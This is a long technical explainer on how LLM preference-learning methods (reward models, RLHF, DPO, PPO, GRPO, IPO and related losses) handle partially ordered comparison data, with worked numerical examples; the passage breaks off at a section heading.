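# Learning from partially ordered preference data: what alignment algorithms share and where they differ

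## What a preference dataset records

Preference learning is a stage of large language model training in which the model learns from judgements that some responses to a request are better than others. It normally comes after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers. Developers use it to teach qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can specify, such as tact or the right level of detail. The judgements may come from paid annotators, users, another language model or automatic tests. O'Connor (2025) points out in the university lecture slides *Instructions and Alignment (II)* that judges need only an opinion about the finished answer and don't have to know how to write a good one.

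Some alignment algorithms fit a separate scoring model to preference judgements and then train the language model against its scores. Others, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the language model on the judgements directly. They all start from the same kind of incomplete data. A language model can write an enormous number of responses to any request, but annotators see only a handful and often compare only some of those. The result is at best a partial order, which is a ranking that leaves some pairs of responses unranked. Much of the difference between the algorithms is in how they treat the unranked pairs.

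### The vocabulary of training

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model, and a response is one complete output. The model generates a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, and assigns each token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. A language model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

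Before preference training, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example responses. They then freeze a copy, called the reference model, and most methods penalise the policy, the model being trained, for moving too far from it. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of a response and the reference model's, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If only two responses were possible and the reference model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that gave each of them 0.5 would have a divergence of about 0.51.

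The compared responses can come from the policy or from elsewhere. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses "on-policy" only for data that the policy generates at each step of its training. It calls all other data off-policy, including responses that the same model generated before training began.

Researchers often report the outcome of training as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The win rate depends on the judge. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and human annotators judge the same 266 pairs of responses. Their own model won 67.3% of comparisons on average according to GPT-4, 76.1% according to Claude 3 Sonnet, and 64.3% according to the majority vote of three people.

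### Orders, ties and gaps

A ≻ B means "response A is better than response B". A strict partial order is a collection of such statements in which no response is better than itself and the relation is transitive: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. It follows that two responses can never each be better than the other. A strict partial order need not compare every pair of responses. If it does, it is a total order, or complete ranking. A common intermediate case is a ranking with ties, in which the judge sorts the responses into levels. Each response is better than every response on the levels below, and responses on the same level count as equally good.

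A dataset might contain four responses and four judgements: A ≻ B, A ≻ C, B ≻ D and C ≻ D. Transitivity implies A ≻ D, so five of the six possible pairs are ordered. The judgements don't imply an order for the sixth pair, B and C, so these two responses are incomparable. A linear extension of a partial order is a complete ranking that agrees with every statement in it. This order has exactly two, A B C D and A C B D, so the judgements exclude 22 of the 24 possible rankings.

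The order does not record why B and C are unranked, though the reason matters. A judge may have read both and found them equally good. This tie is evidence about their relative quality, and a model that scores B far above C contradicts it. Or the judge may have read both and been unable to rank them, because B was accurate but curt while C was courteous but wrong on a detail. It is also possible that nobody compared B and C, in which case one more label might settle how they rank. Datasets often store all three cases in the same way, or do not store them at all.

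A missing comparison cannot automatically be treated as a tie. Suppose a judge has said A ≻ B, and nobody has compared C with anything. If every missing comparison were a tie, C would be equal to both A and B, which would make A and B equal and contradict the judge. C may belong above both responses, between them or below them.

Ties and gaps are also merged in work outside language models. *Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer, 2011), which addresses problems such as combining the results of several search engines, uses a special symbol in its ranking functions for an item that a search engine has not ranked. But when the rankings are converted into pairwise preferences, a pair with an unranked item and a pair with equal scores both get the value ½, which the paper treats as an abstention.

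### What the common formats yield

The simplest format is a single pair. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI developer Anthropic, holds about 170,000 chats. Gao and colleagues describe these as chats in which an AI assistant gives two replies and a person marks the better one. In an example adapted by O'Connor, a user asks whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen reply says that it can help but warns about the smell. The rejected reply says that garlic should work because it might be among the best natural antibiotics. Each record shows only that one reply was preferred to the other, written A ≻ B, and not how either compares with other possible replies.

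*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 response pairs that records which response annotators prefer and how strongly. Annotators choose one of six labels, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, but annotators can instead report that neither response is valid. Three to five people label each pair. The team discards any pair that drew a "neither" label. For each remaining pair, it keeps the three labels closest to one another. If these differ by more than two points, it discards the pair; otherwise, it rounds their average to the nearest whole number.

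Some of the averages round to zero, and the released data show these pairs as A = B, although annotators could not choose a tie. Under the rules just given, an average rounds to zero only when the three labels are all 1 or −1 and split two to one, so the annotators agreed that the difference was slight but disagreed about which response was better. Wang and colleagues keep these pairs in the release but exclude them when training reward models. The number of these near-ties also depends on the labelling process. Labels cluster around zero in the multilingual part of the dataset and around −2 and 2 in the English parts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is either a different annotation company's habits or easier prompts.

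A ranking of several responses gives a total order, or ordered groups if the annotator may mark ties. OpenAI collected rankings like this for InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human preferences. A ranking of N responses contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs. Writing out all six preserves the full order, with some repetition, since the three pairs of neighbours already imply the rest. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) criticises this practice, but its objection is to the training loss, which makes no use of transitivity when it treats the six pairs as independent examples.

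UltraFeedback is the best-known example of a dataset that records scores on a scale. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts and, for each, had four models from a pool of 17 write a response. GPT-4 then scored all four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To train a reward model, they averaged each response's four scores. Ranking the responses by average puts them in ordered groups, where responses with equal averages share a group.

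Averaging also hides conflicts between aspects. Suppose one response scores 5 for instruction following, 2 for truthfulness, 3 for honesty and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 3, 4, 4 and 3. Neither is better on every aspect, but both average 3.5, so they appear tied. One more point for truthfulness would raise the first response's average to 3.75 and make it the winner, even though the second would still be more truthful.

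Converting scores to comparisons discards the size of the difference, so 5 against 1 and 5 against 4 become the same preference. But it also avoids the assumption that a rating of 7 means the same thing to every user, an advantage Cohen and colleagues noted for film ratings.

Thumbs up or down on single responses yield much less order. If a prompt has three approved responses and two rejected ones, each approved response ranks above each rejected one, which gives six ordered pairs. The other four pairs are unordered, and sharing a label does not mean that two responses are equally good. If each prompt has only one response, as when a user rates the answer on the screen, there are no pairs to compare and the order is empty. The label still records whether the response met the rater's standard, which a comparison alone does not, since the better of two responses may still be bad.

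Pass/fail tests produce responses that are incomparable in the strict sense. Suppose four programs are run on three unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour). The first program passes all three tests, the second passes tests 1 and 2, the third passes tests 2 and 3, and the fourth passes only test 2. If one program is better than another only when it passes every test the other passes and at least one more, the order is the same as in the earlier example, with the first program at the top, the fourth at the bottom, and the middle two incomparable. If programs were ranked by number of passes, the middle two would be tied with two each. Liu and colleagues mention this case, in which programs pass different tests at the same rate, and group such programs with true ties. Whether that is harmless depends on the ranking loss, as a later section discusses.

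### From four scores to one pair

Many training methods take pairs as input, so whoever prepares scored data must choose which pairs to keep. Suppose GPT-4's average scores for four responses are 4.75 for A, 4.0 for B, 4.0 for C and 2.5 for D. These scores give five ordered pairs and one tie. A simple recipe keeps the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected, which leaves only A ≻ D.

That single pair is compatible with 12 of the 24 complete rankings, where the five ordered pairs were compatible with two. The data no longer include B and C, so they no longer show that a middling response is still better than D. The tie between B and C is also lost, as is the margin of 2.25 points between A and D, unless the dataset stores it separately. One pair per prompt comes to at most 63,967 pairs across the dataset, while Cui and colleagues counted 340,025. (Six pairs per prompt would make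 383,802, and dropping pairs with equal scores could explain the shortfall.) An advantage of the recipe is that the scorer is probably least likely to have misordered the pair with the widest gap. Experiments would have to show whether this outweighs the lost information.

### A number for every response

Most of the methods in this field connect comparisons to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score s and makes the probability of a judgement depend only on the difference between two scores:

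P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, and equal scores give 0.5. The difference is the logarithm of the odds in favour of A, so each extra point multiplies those odds by about 2.7. In training, the judgements are known and the algorithm looks for scores that make them probable. The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea from pairs to whole rankings.

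A model of this type cannot leave a pair unranked, because it gives every response a numerical score and any two numbers can be compared. Suppose that training on the four judgements A ≻ B, A ≻ C, B ≻ D and C ≻ D produces scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 for A, B, C and D. The model then assigns the four judgements probabilities between 0.73 and 0.88. The same scores also imply a probability of 0.62 that a judge would prefer B to C, although the data contain no information about how B compares with C. Equal scores for B and C would still imply a prediction, since a probability of 0.5 means that judges would divide evenly. *ContraSolver* (Zhang, Yin and Wan, 2024) lists the comparability of every pair of responses among the model's assumptions.

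A scoring model is useful because it can rate responses that no annotator has seen, and it may fill the gaps well if it has learned from other prompts what people tend to prefer in cases like B and C. But the completed ranking depends on the model's assumptions and on generalisation from other data, so two methods that fit the same judgements equally well can complete it differently.

### Labels that do not form an order

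Even the partial order is an idealisation, because annotators can record A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. This cycle violates a partial order, since transitivity would make A better than itself. Cohen and colleagues therefore defined feedback as an arbitrary set of pairs, which may contain contradictions. Zhang and colleagues often found cycles when they had language models compare their own responses. Human annotators also disagree with each other. When Cui and colleagues asked three annotators to label 400 pairs as win, tie or loss, any two of them agreed on only 55 to 58% of the pairs, compared with the 33% expected from random labelling.

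Cycles can arise by chance rather than from incoherent preferences. If three responses are equally good and each comparison is a coin toss, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The Bradley–Terry model can account for such cycles because it treats each label as a random event. It cannot represent a population of judges whose preferences are truly cyclic, a problem covered in the later section on comparisons that form no order.

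Published datasets can also look more consistent than the labels originally collected for them. HelpSteer3's annotators have a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing outlying labels and pairs with large disagreements. They credit that filtering for part of the result.

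## How one set of comparisons yields reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO both fit Bradley–Terry scores to the collected labels. RLHF keeps the scores in a separate reward model, while DPO computes them from the policy's probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives DPO from the objective that RLHF already used. The two methods produce the same policy under certain conditions, which real training only partly meets.

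### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single score. Let σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns a difference of scores into a Bradley–Terry probability, and let y_w and y_l be the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. Maximum likelihood selects the reward model that gives the observed labels the highest joint probability. This is the same as minimising

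L(r) = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the dataset. A pair adds 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.31 when the chosen response trails by one point.

Only differences between responses to the same prompt enter this loss, so the scores have no natural zero.

Repeated labels of the same pair can determine the difference between its two scores. If 73 of 100 judges prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference is log(73/27), or about 1. If one judge labels the pair once, no finite difference fits best, since the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. This is true of every comparison in the earlier example, in which A beats B and C and both of them beat D. If each response's score could be set freely, a developer could push the loss arbitrarily close to zero by spreading the scores out, whether B or C scores higher. Real reward models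 still produce moderate scores, because one network has to fit many prompts and training stops after a limited number of steps.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

RLHF then looks for a policy π that earns a high average score without moving far from the reference model π_ref. For each prompt, the objective is

J(π) = average of r(x, y) over responses from π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The penalty keeps the policy close to responses that the reward model is likely to score accurately. It also makes the policy less likely to give the same high-scoring answer every time.

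This objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over responses from π, so they fit under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)])

The quantities in square brackets do not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution:

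π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Lambert works through the algebra line by line in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

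Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the less likely one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the higher-scoring response's odds by about 2.7, raising its probability to 0.23. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability exceeds 0.999. Yet a one-point lead means that only 73% of judgements favour that response. With the weaker penalty, the optimal policy almost never produces the other response, even though 27% of judgements favour it.

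### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

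L_DPO = −average of log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of r. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference model, and training needs no new samples.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The model's probability for the observed label is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47. Before training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69.

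The gradient shows how a training step changes the policy. With r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

∇L_DPO = −β × average of σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

A step against this gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) scales the step and equals the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the wrong label. That probability is 0.38 in the example. It would be 0.62 if the two log-ratios were swapped, and under 0.01 for a pair with a margin of 5. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly or only narrowly gets right. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this factor.

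Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, although the policy has become less likely to produce the chosen response. Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* that DPO can widen the margin by lowering the probability of the rejected response faster than that of the chosen one.

### What reinforcement learning does with the comparisons

RLHF no longer uses the comparisons once the reward model is trained. The policy generates new responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts β log(π_θ/π_ref) from each score as the KL penalty and raises the probability of the responses with high resulting scores.

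Reinforcement learning algorithms subtract a baseline from each response's score, and the remainder is called the advantage. Without a baseline, if every response to an easy prompt scores about 3, the updates push up the probability of all of them. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a baseline leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the updates less noisy. DPO doesn't need one because it compares two responses, and any part of the reward they share cancels.

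Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, obtains its baseline from another network, the value function. This network predicts the final reward from a partly written response, and a token's advantage estimates how much better things turned out than predicted. In the account in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the reward model helps to train the value function as well as the policy. For each token, PPO takes the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the response, and maximises

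min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage started at a probability of 0.30, the objective offers no further gain once the probability passes 0.36. This limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does not use a value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Suppose four responses score 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8. Their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is about 0.71. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.26, 0.14, 0.14 and −1.54. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, and the update uses the same clipped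 ratio as PPO. In its original form, GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of deducting it from the reward.

If the annotators left B and C incomparable and the reward model happens to score B higher, both algorithms treat the difference in scores the same way as one that the annotators' labels support.

### When the two routes reach the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and each stage of training finds its exact optimum. When the objective includes a reference model, the result also requires the policy class to contain the best-fitting policy.

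Suppose the best-fitting reward function is β log(π/π_ref), the implicit reward of some policy π. Substituting it into the formula for the optimal policy gives π_ref × (π/π_ref) = π, with Z(x) equal to 1. Reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that DPO would have found by fitting the labels directly.

The proof holds even if the data are poor or the judges do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the shared solution may still be a poor one. Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, with equal numbers of comparisons. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the optimum for both methods is the reference model, despite these strong preferences. If the judges do follow the Bradley–Terry model, enough labels will recover the true reward differences between compared responses, and the shared solution can then be the best policy for the true rewards.

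Rafailov and colleagues also proved that for any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt, which does not affect how responses to the same prompt compare. But that policy may need to assign probabilities that a neural network with a limited number of parameters cannot represent.

### Responses that nobody compared

If each response's score were fitted independently, any score for a response that nobody compared would fit the labels equally well. In practice, the network scores such a response based on what it has in common with the responses that judges compared.

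*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can work, using responses with numerical features. In a simplified version of its example, the score is a straight-line function of one feature, and three responses have feature values of 0, ½ and 1. If judges' comparisons show that the second response scores one point higher than the first, the third must score one point higher than the second, even though nobody compared the third with either of the others. This inference can fail if the score isn't a straight-line function of the feature.

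They also ran a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and drew 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50. The best response was not in the data. Both DPO and a reinforcement learning method raised its probability, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. In another simulation, 500 responses shared no features and the pairs covered only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although it had no information about their quality. So when the probability of the preferred responses falls, the model may have generalised successfully, or it may only have moved probability to responses of unknown quality.

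Song and colleagues based their theory of the gap between the two methods on this weakness. Suppose the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each and never produces C, and judges divide evenly between A and B. A policy with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 has the same DPO loss as the reference model, because the log-ratios of A and B have fallen by the same amount. But its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because it sometimes produces C and the reference model never does. The DPO loss does not reflect this because it is computed only on pairs of A and B, whereas RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, which would include C.

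Their theorems assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded true rewards, that the compared responses come from the reference model, and that the learned rewards have a small mean squared error, ε, on such responses. Global coverage means that a single constant C limits the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every response and every policy that training could produce. Under this condition, the DPO policy falls short of the best achievable J by at most an amount proportional to C√ε. Without global coverage, some policy meets the same error condition and has an objective value of minus infinity.

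RLHF needs the ratio to be limited only for policies near the reference model. If the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. Moving away from the reference model can raise the average reward by at most 2R, and the KL penalty for a larger divergence would exceed that gain. The bound on RLHF's shortfall has the same form as DPO's, with a constant that is no larger.

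This is consistent with the proof that the two methods coincide, which applies when the reward model and the policy represent the same functions. Here the reward model's outputs are bounded, as they are when developers clip or normalise rewards, but DPO's log-ratios are not.

The theorems identify a weakness better than they predict its size. Language models normally give every response some probability, so the infinite case does not arise, but the constants can be enormous. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.01, the response has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. RLHF's limit on KL divergence can also be loose. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the limit is 100. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even a bounded divergence permits exponentially large ratios.

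In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, as the theory suggests, reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate against reference summaries from 44% to 51%. That win rate was still below published results for PPO, so the missing penalty probably doesn't fully explain the gap between DPO and PPO.

### When the policy cannot express the rewards

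DPO can fail even when the reference model covers every response evenly and labels are unlimited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) showed that DPO fits the implicit reward function whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often it occurs in the data. If the policy can match the true rewards exactly, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, DPO can't fit every comparison, and the most frequent ones have the most influence on the result.

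Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. In the reference model θ is zero, so all three are equally likely. Raising the first response's probability relative to the third's requires raising θ, which lowers the second's probability even though the second response has the highest reward. The table shows the results for β = 1 when one kind of pair vastly outnumbers the others.

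| Policy | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly first against second | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

The judges' preferences are the same in every row. Only how often they compare each pair of responses changes, and this determines whether DPO makes the best response more or less likely. When they compare the first and third responses most often, the average reward falls below the reference model's, even though every label comes from the correct Bradley–Terry probabilities.

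RLHF avoids DPO's mistake in this example because its reward model can score the three responses independently. With a reward model restricted to the same one-parameter family, RLHF would make the same mistake, as the equivalence proof implies.

Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to find the best policy. The guarantee from Song and colleagues still holds, because it also assumes that DPO's implicit rewards are close to the true ones, and this policy cannot meet that assumption.

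The general analysis also assumes that RLHF has a perfect reward model and that the policy's log-probabilities are approximately linear in its parameters. The linear approximation is accurate when β is large and the policy stays near the reference model. Large language models are far more flexible than the example's one-parameter policy, so the example cannot show how much their limited flexibility matters. Gopalan and colleagues argue that the problem remains because the number of possible prompts and responses is vastly larger than the number of parameters.

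Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to each response's implicit reward during training and penalises corrections that would change the solution RLHF aims for. In one test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured how often it gave the chosen response the higher score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Relative to the starting model, accuracy rose 32% with AuxDPO and 14% with DPO. This fits the theory, but the extra flexibility might help for other reasons, and the test did not measure how far the true rewards were from those the policy could represent.

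### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues noted that a reward model learns only from the labels, so it cannot contain more information about human preferences than the labels do. Fresh responses from the policy add no human judgements either. Yet in their experiments, and in others covered in a later section, training on fresh responses with reward-model scores worked better than DPO on the original pairs. They used the same regularisation for both, which is evidence against coverage as the full explanation.

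They propose that the reason is the difference between recognising a good response and producing one. In a maze, an example they mention in a related argument, a model that scores routes needs to learn that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is good, while a model that produces routes needs to know which way to turn in every cell. If the scoring rule is simpler, fewer labels may be enough to learn it. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple scoring rules, while DPO searches among all the policies the network can represent.

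The argument's two main assumptions are that the true reward function is simpler than its optimal policy and that the reward model can learn simple functions from fewer examples. Swamy and colleagues support the second with earlier research on neural networks but do not prove it for language models. Their theorem shows that RLHF finds the policy that best fits the labels among those optimal for simple rewards. The theorem requires that the policy class contain the exact optimum for the fitted reward and that the implicit reward of the best policy in this restricted group also be simple.

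The tests used Pythia language models on summarisation. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards when both started from the same checkpoint and data. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as ones the policy's size, which suggests that judging a summary takes less capacity than writing one. Nearly tripling the training data with additional prompts barely improved the result, so extra samples alone did not seem to make the search easier.

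Swamy and colleagues found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives they considered. It should matter less for tasks where a good response is as hard to recognise as to write. The only practical way they know to restrict DPO to policies that are optimal for simple rewards is to fit a reward model first and then use reinforcement learning.

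## What theory says each loss on pairs or single responses asks for

DPO scores each response by its log-ratio to the reference model and trains on the difference between the two scores in a pair. Later methods changed the score, the way the loss uses it, or both. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) classifies them by both features. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, regardless of the difference between them.

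### Ways to score a response

Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 50. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −82 and −57, and the policy gives them −80 and −60. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3, as in the earlier DPO example.

| Score | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the reference model | 2 | −3 |
| Log-probability | −80 | −60 |
| Average log-probability per token | −0.8 | −1.2 |
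| Log-odds | −0.20 | −0.84 |

The policy ranks the pair correctly by log-ratio, but it is still almost 500 million times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one. This is largely because the rejected response is half as long, and each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this effect and puts the chosen response ahead again.

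The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the exponential of the average log-probability, here 0.45 and 0.30. The averaging matters because if p were the probability of the whole response, about e⁻⁸⁰, 1 − p would be indistinguishable from 1 and the log-odds would equal the log-probability.

### Three losses on the log-ratio gap

Let h be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, so h is 5 in the example. Three well-known losses differ only in what they do with h:

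- DPO (logistic): log(1 + exp(−βh))
- SLiC (hinge): max(0, 1 − βh)
- IPO (squared): (h − 1/(2β))²

The logistic loss keeps falling as h grows, but more and more slowly. The hinge loss reaches zero at h = 1/β and stays there. The squared loss reaches zero at h = 1/(2β) and rises again after that.

The hinge loss comes from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, where it had a different score. Their loss for sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) is

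max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x)) − λ log π_θ(y_ref|x)

where y_ref is either an example response from the fine-tuning data or the best of several responses sampled from the SFT model. They chose the hinge for its simplicity and its natural fit to pairwise feedback. The last term keeps the policy near the SFT model, as a KL penalty would, but without a second copy of the model in memory. Because the hinge uses raw log-probabilities, it treats the example pair as badly misordered. With δ = 1 its value is 21, and it will keep pushing at full strength until the longer response becomes more probable than the shorter one.

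Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, replaced the raw log-probabilities with log-ratios and dropped the last term, which gives the version in the list. Their aim was to place all three losses in one family, GPO, whose members have the form f(βh) for a convex function f that slopes downwards at zero. They reasoned that deciding which of two responses is better is a binary classification problem, so any of the losses statisticians have studied for that problem over decades yields a preference method. For instance, the exponential loss from AdaBoost, an older classification algorithm, gives exp(−βh). They also proved that DPO's link to reinforcement learning holds across the family. The policy that minimises f(βh) is the best KL-penalised policy for a reward model trained with the same f.

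When judges disagree, the gap between A and B that minimises the loss depends on which loss is used. The table shows this gap for each loss at β = 0.1, assuming unlimited labels and a policy that can produce any gap.

| Judges who prefer A | DPO | Hinge | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | anything from −10 to 10 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 46 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 or more | 5 |

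DPO's gap is the log-odds of the judges' preference divided by β, so it grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%. IPO's gap is proportional to the difference between the two responses' shares of the vote. The hinge loss is minimised at the same gap whether 51% or 99% of judges prefer A, so its minimiser depends only on which response the majority prefers.

Near the start of training, when h is small, the losses in this family behave more alike. Tang and colleagues approximate f(βh) with one term that rewards a larger gap and another, proportional to h², that pulls the policy back to the reference model. The relative strength of the pull is β times |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This ratio is ½ for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss, so DPO, which uses the logistic loss, needs roughly twice the β that the squared loss needs for the same pull.

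The approximation has limits. The exponential loss also has a ratio of 1, but in Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments it restrained the policy about as much as the logistic loss, and less than the squared loss, when β was large. The shape of f at large gaps seems to matter more than its curvature at zero. A second limit is that the pull acts only on responses in the dataset, whereas Tang and colleagues show that the KL penalty applies the same pull to the policy's own samples. This difference explains the coverage results of Song and colleagues.

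### IPO and the ΨPO objective

The squared loss comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to avoid the assumption that scores can replace pairwise preferences, so they wrote an objective in terms of preference probabilities:

average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ of comparison responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of a probability. The objective is called ΨPO.

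If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, Ψ turns each probability back into a difference of rewards, and the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. Azar and colleagues object that raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% increases this Ψ as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. They prefer identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses Ψ(q) = q, so the objective is the policy's average win probability minus the KL penalty.

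The optimum has the same form as in RLHF, with a response's average win probability against μ in place of its reward. The gap h between two responses' log-ratios should therefore equal the difference between their average win probabilities, divided by β. Azar and colleagues turned this into a loss on single labels by using each pair in both orders. The label is 1 in the recorded order and 0 in the reverse order, which makes the targets for h 1/β and 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when h is halfway between these targets, at 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1.

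Two conventions can cause confusion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses the name ΨPO for the GPO family, whose losses are convex functions of the log-ratio margin, and credits it to Azar and colleagues. In the original ΨPO, Ψ acts on preference probabilities and need not be convex. The paper also writes IPO's loss as (βh − 1)², as Tang and colleagues do, which puts the target at 1/β, or 10 when β is 0.1. The method is the same as the original IPO, but β in this version is twice the original β.

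### When a preference looks certain

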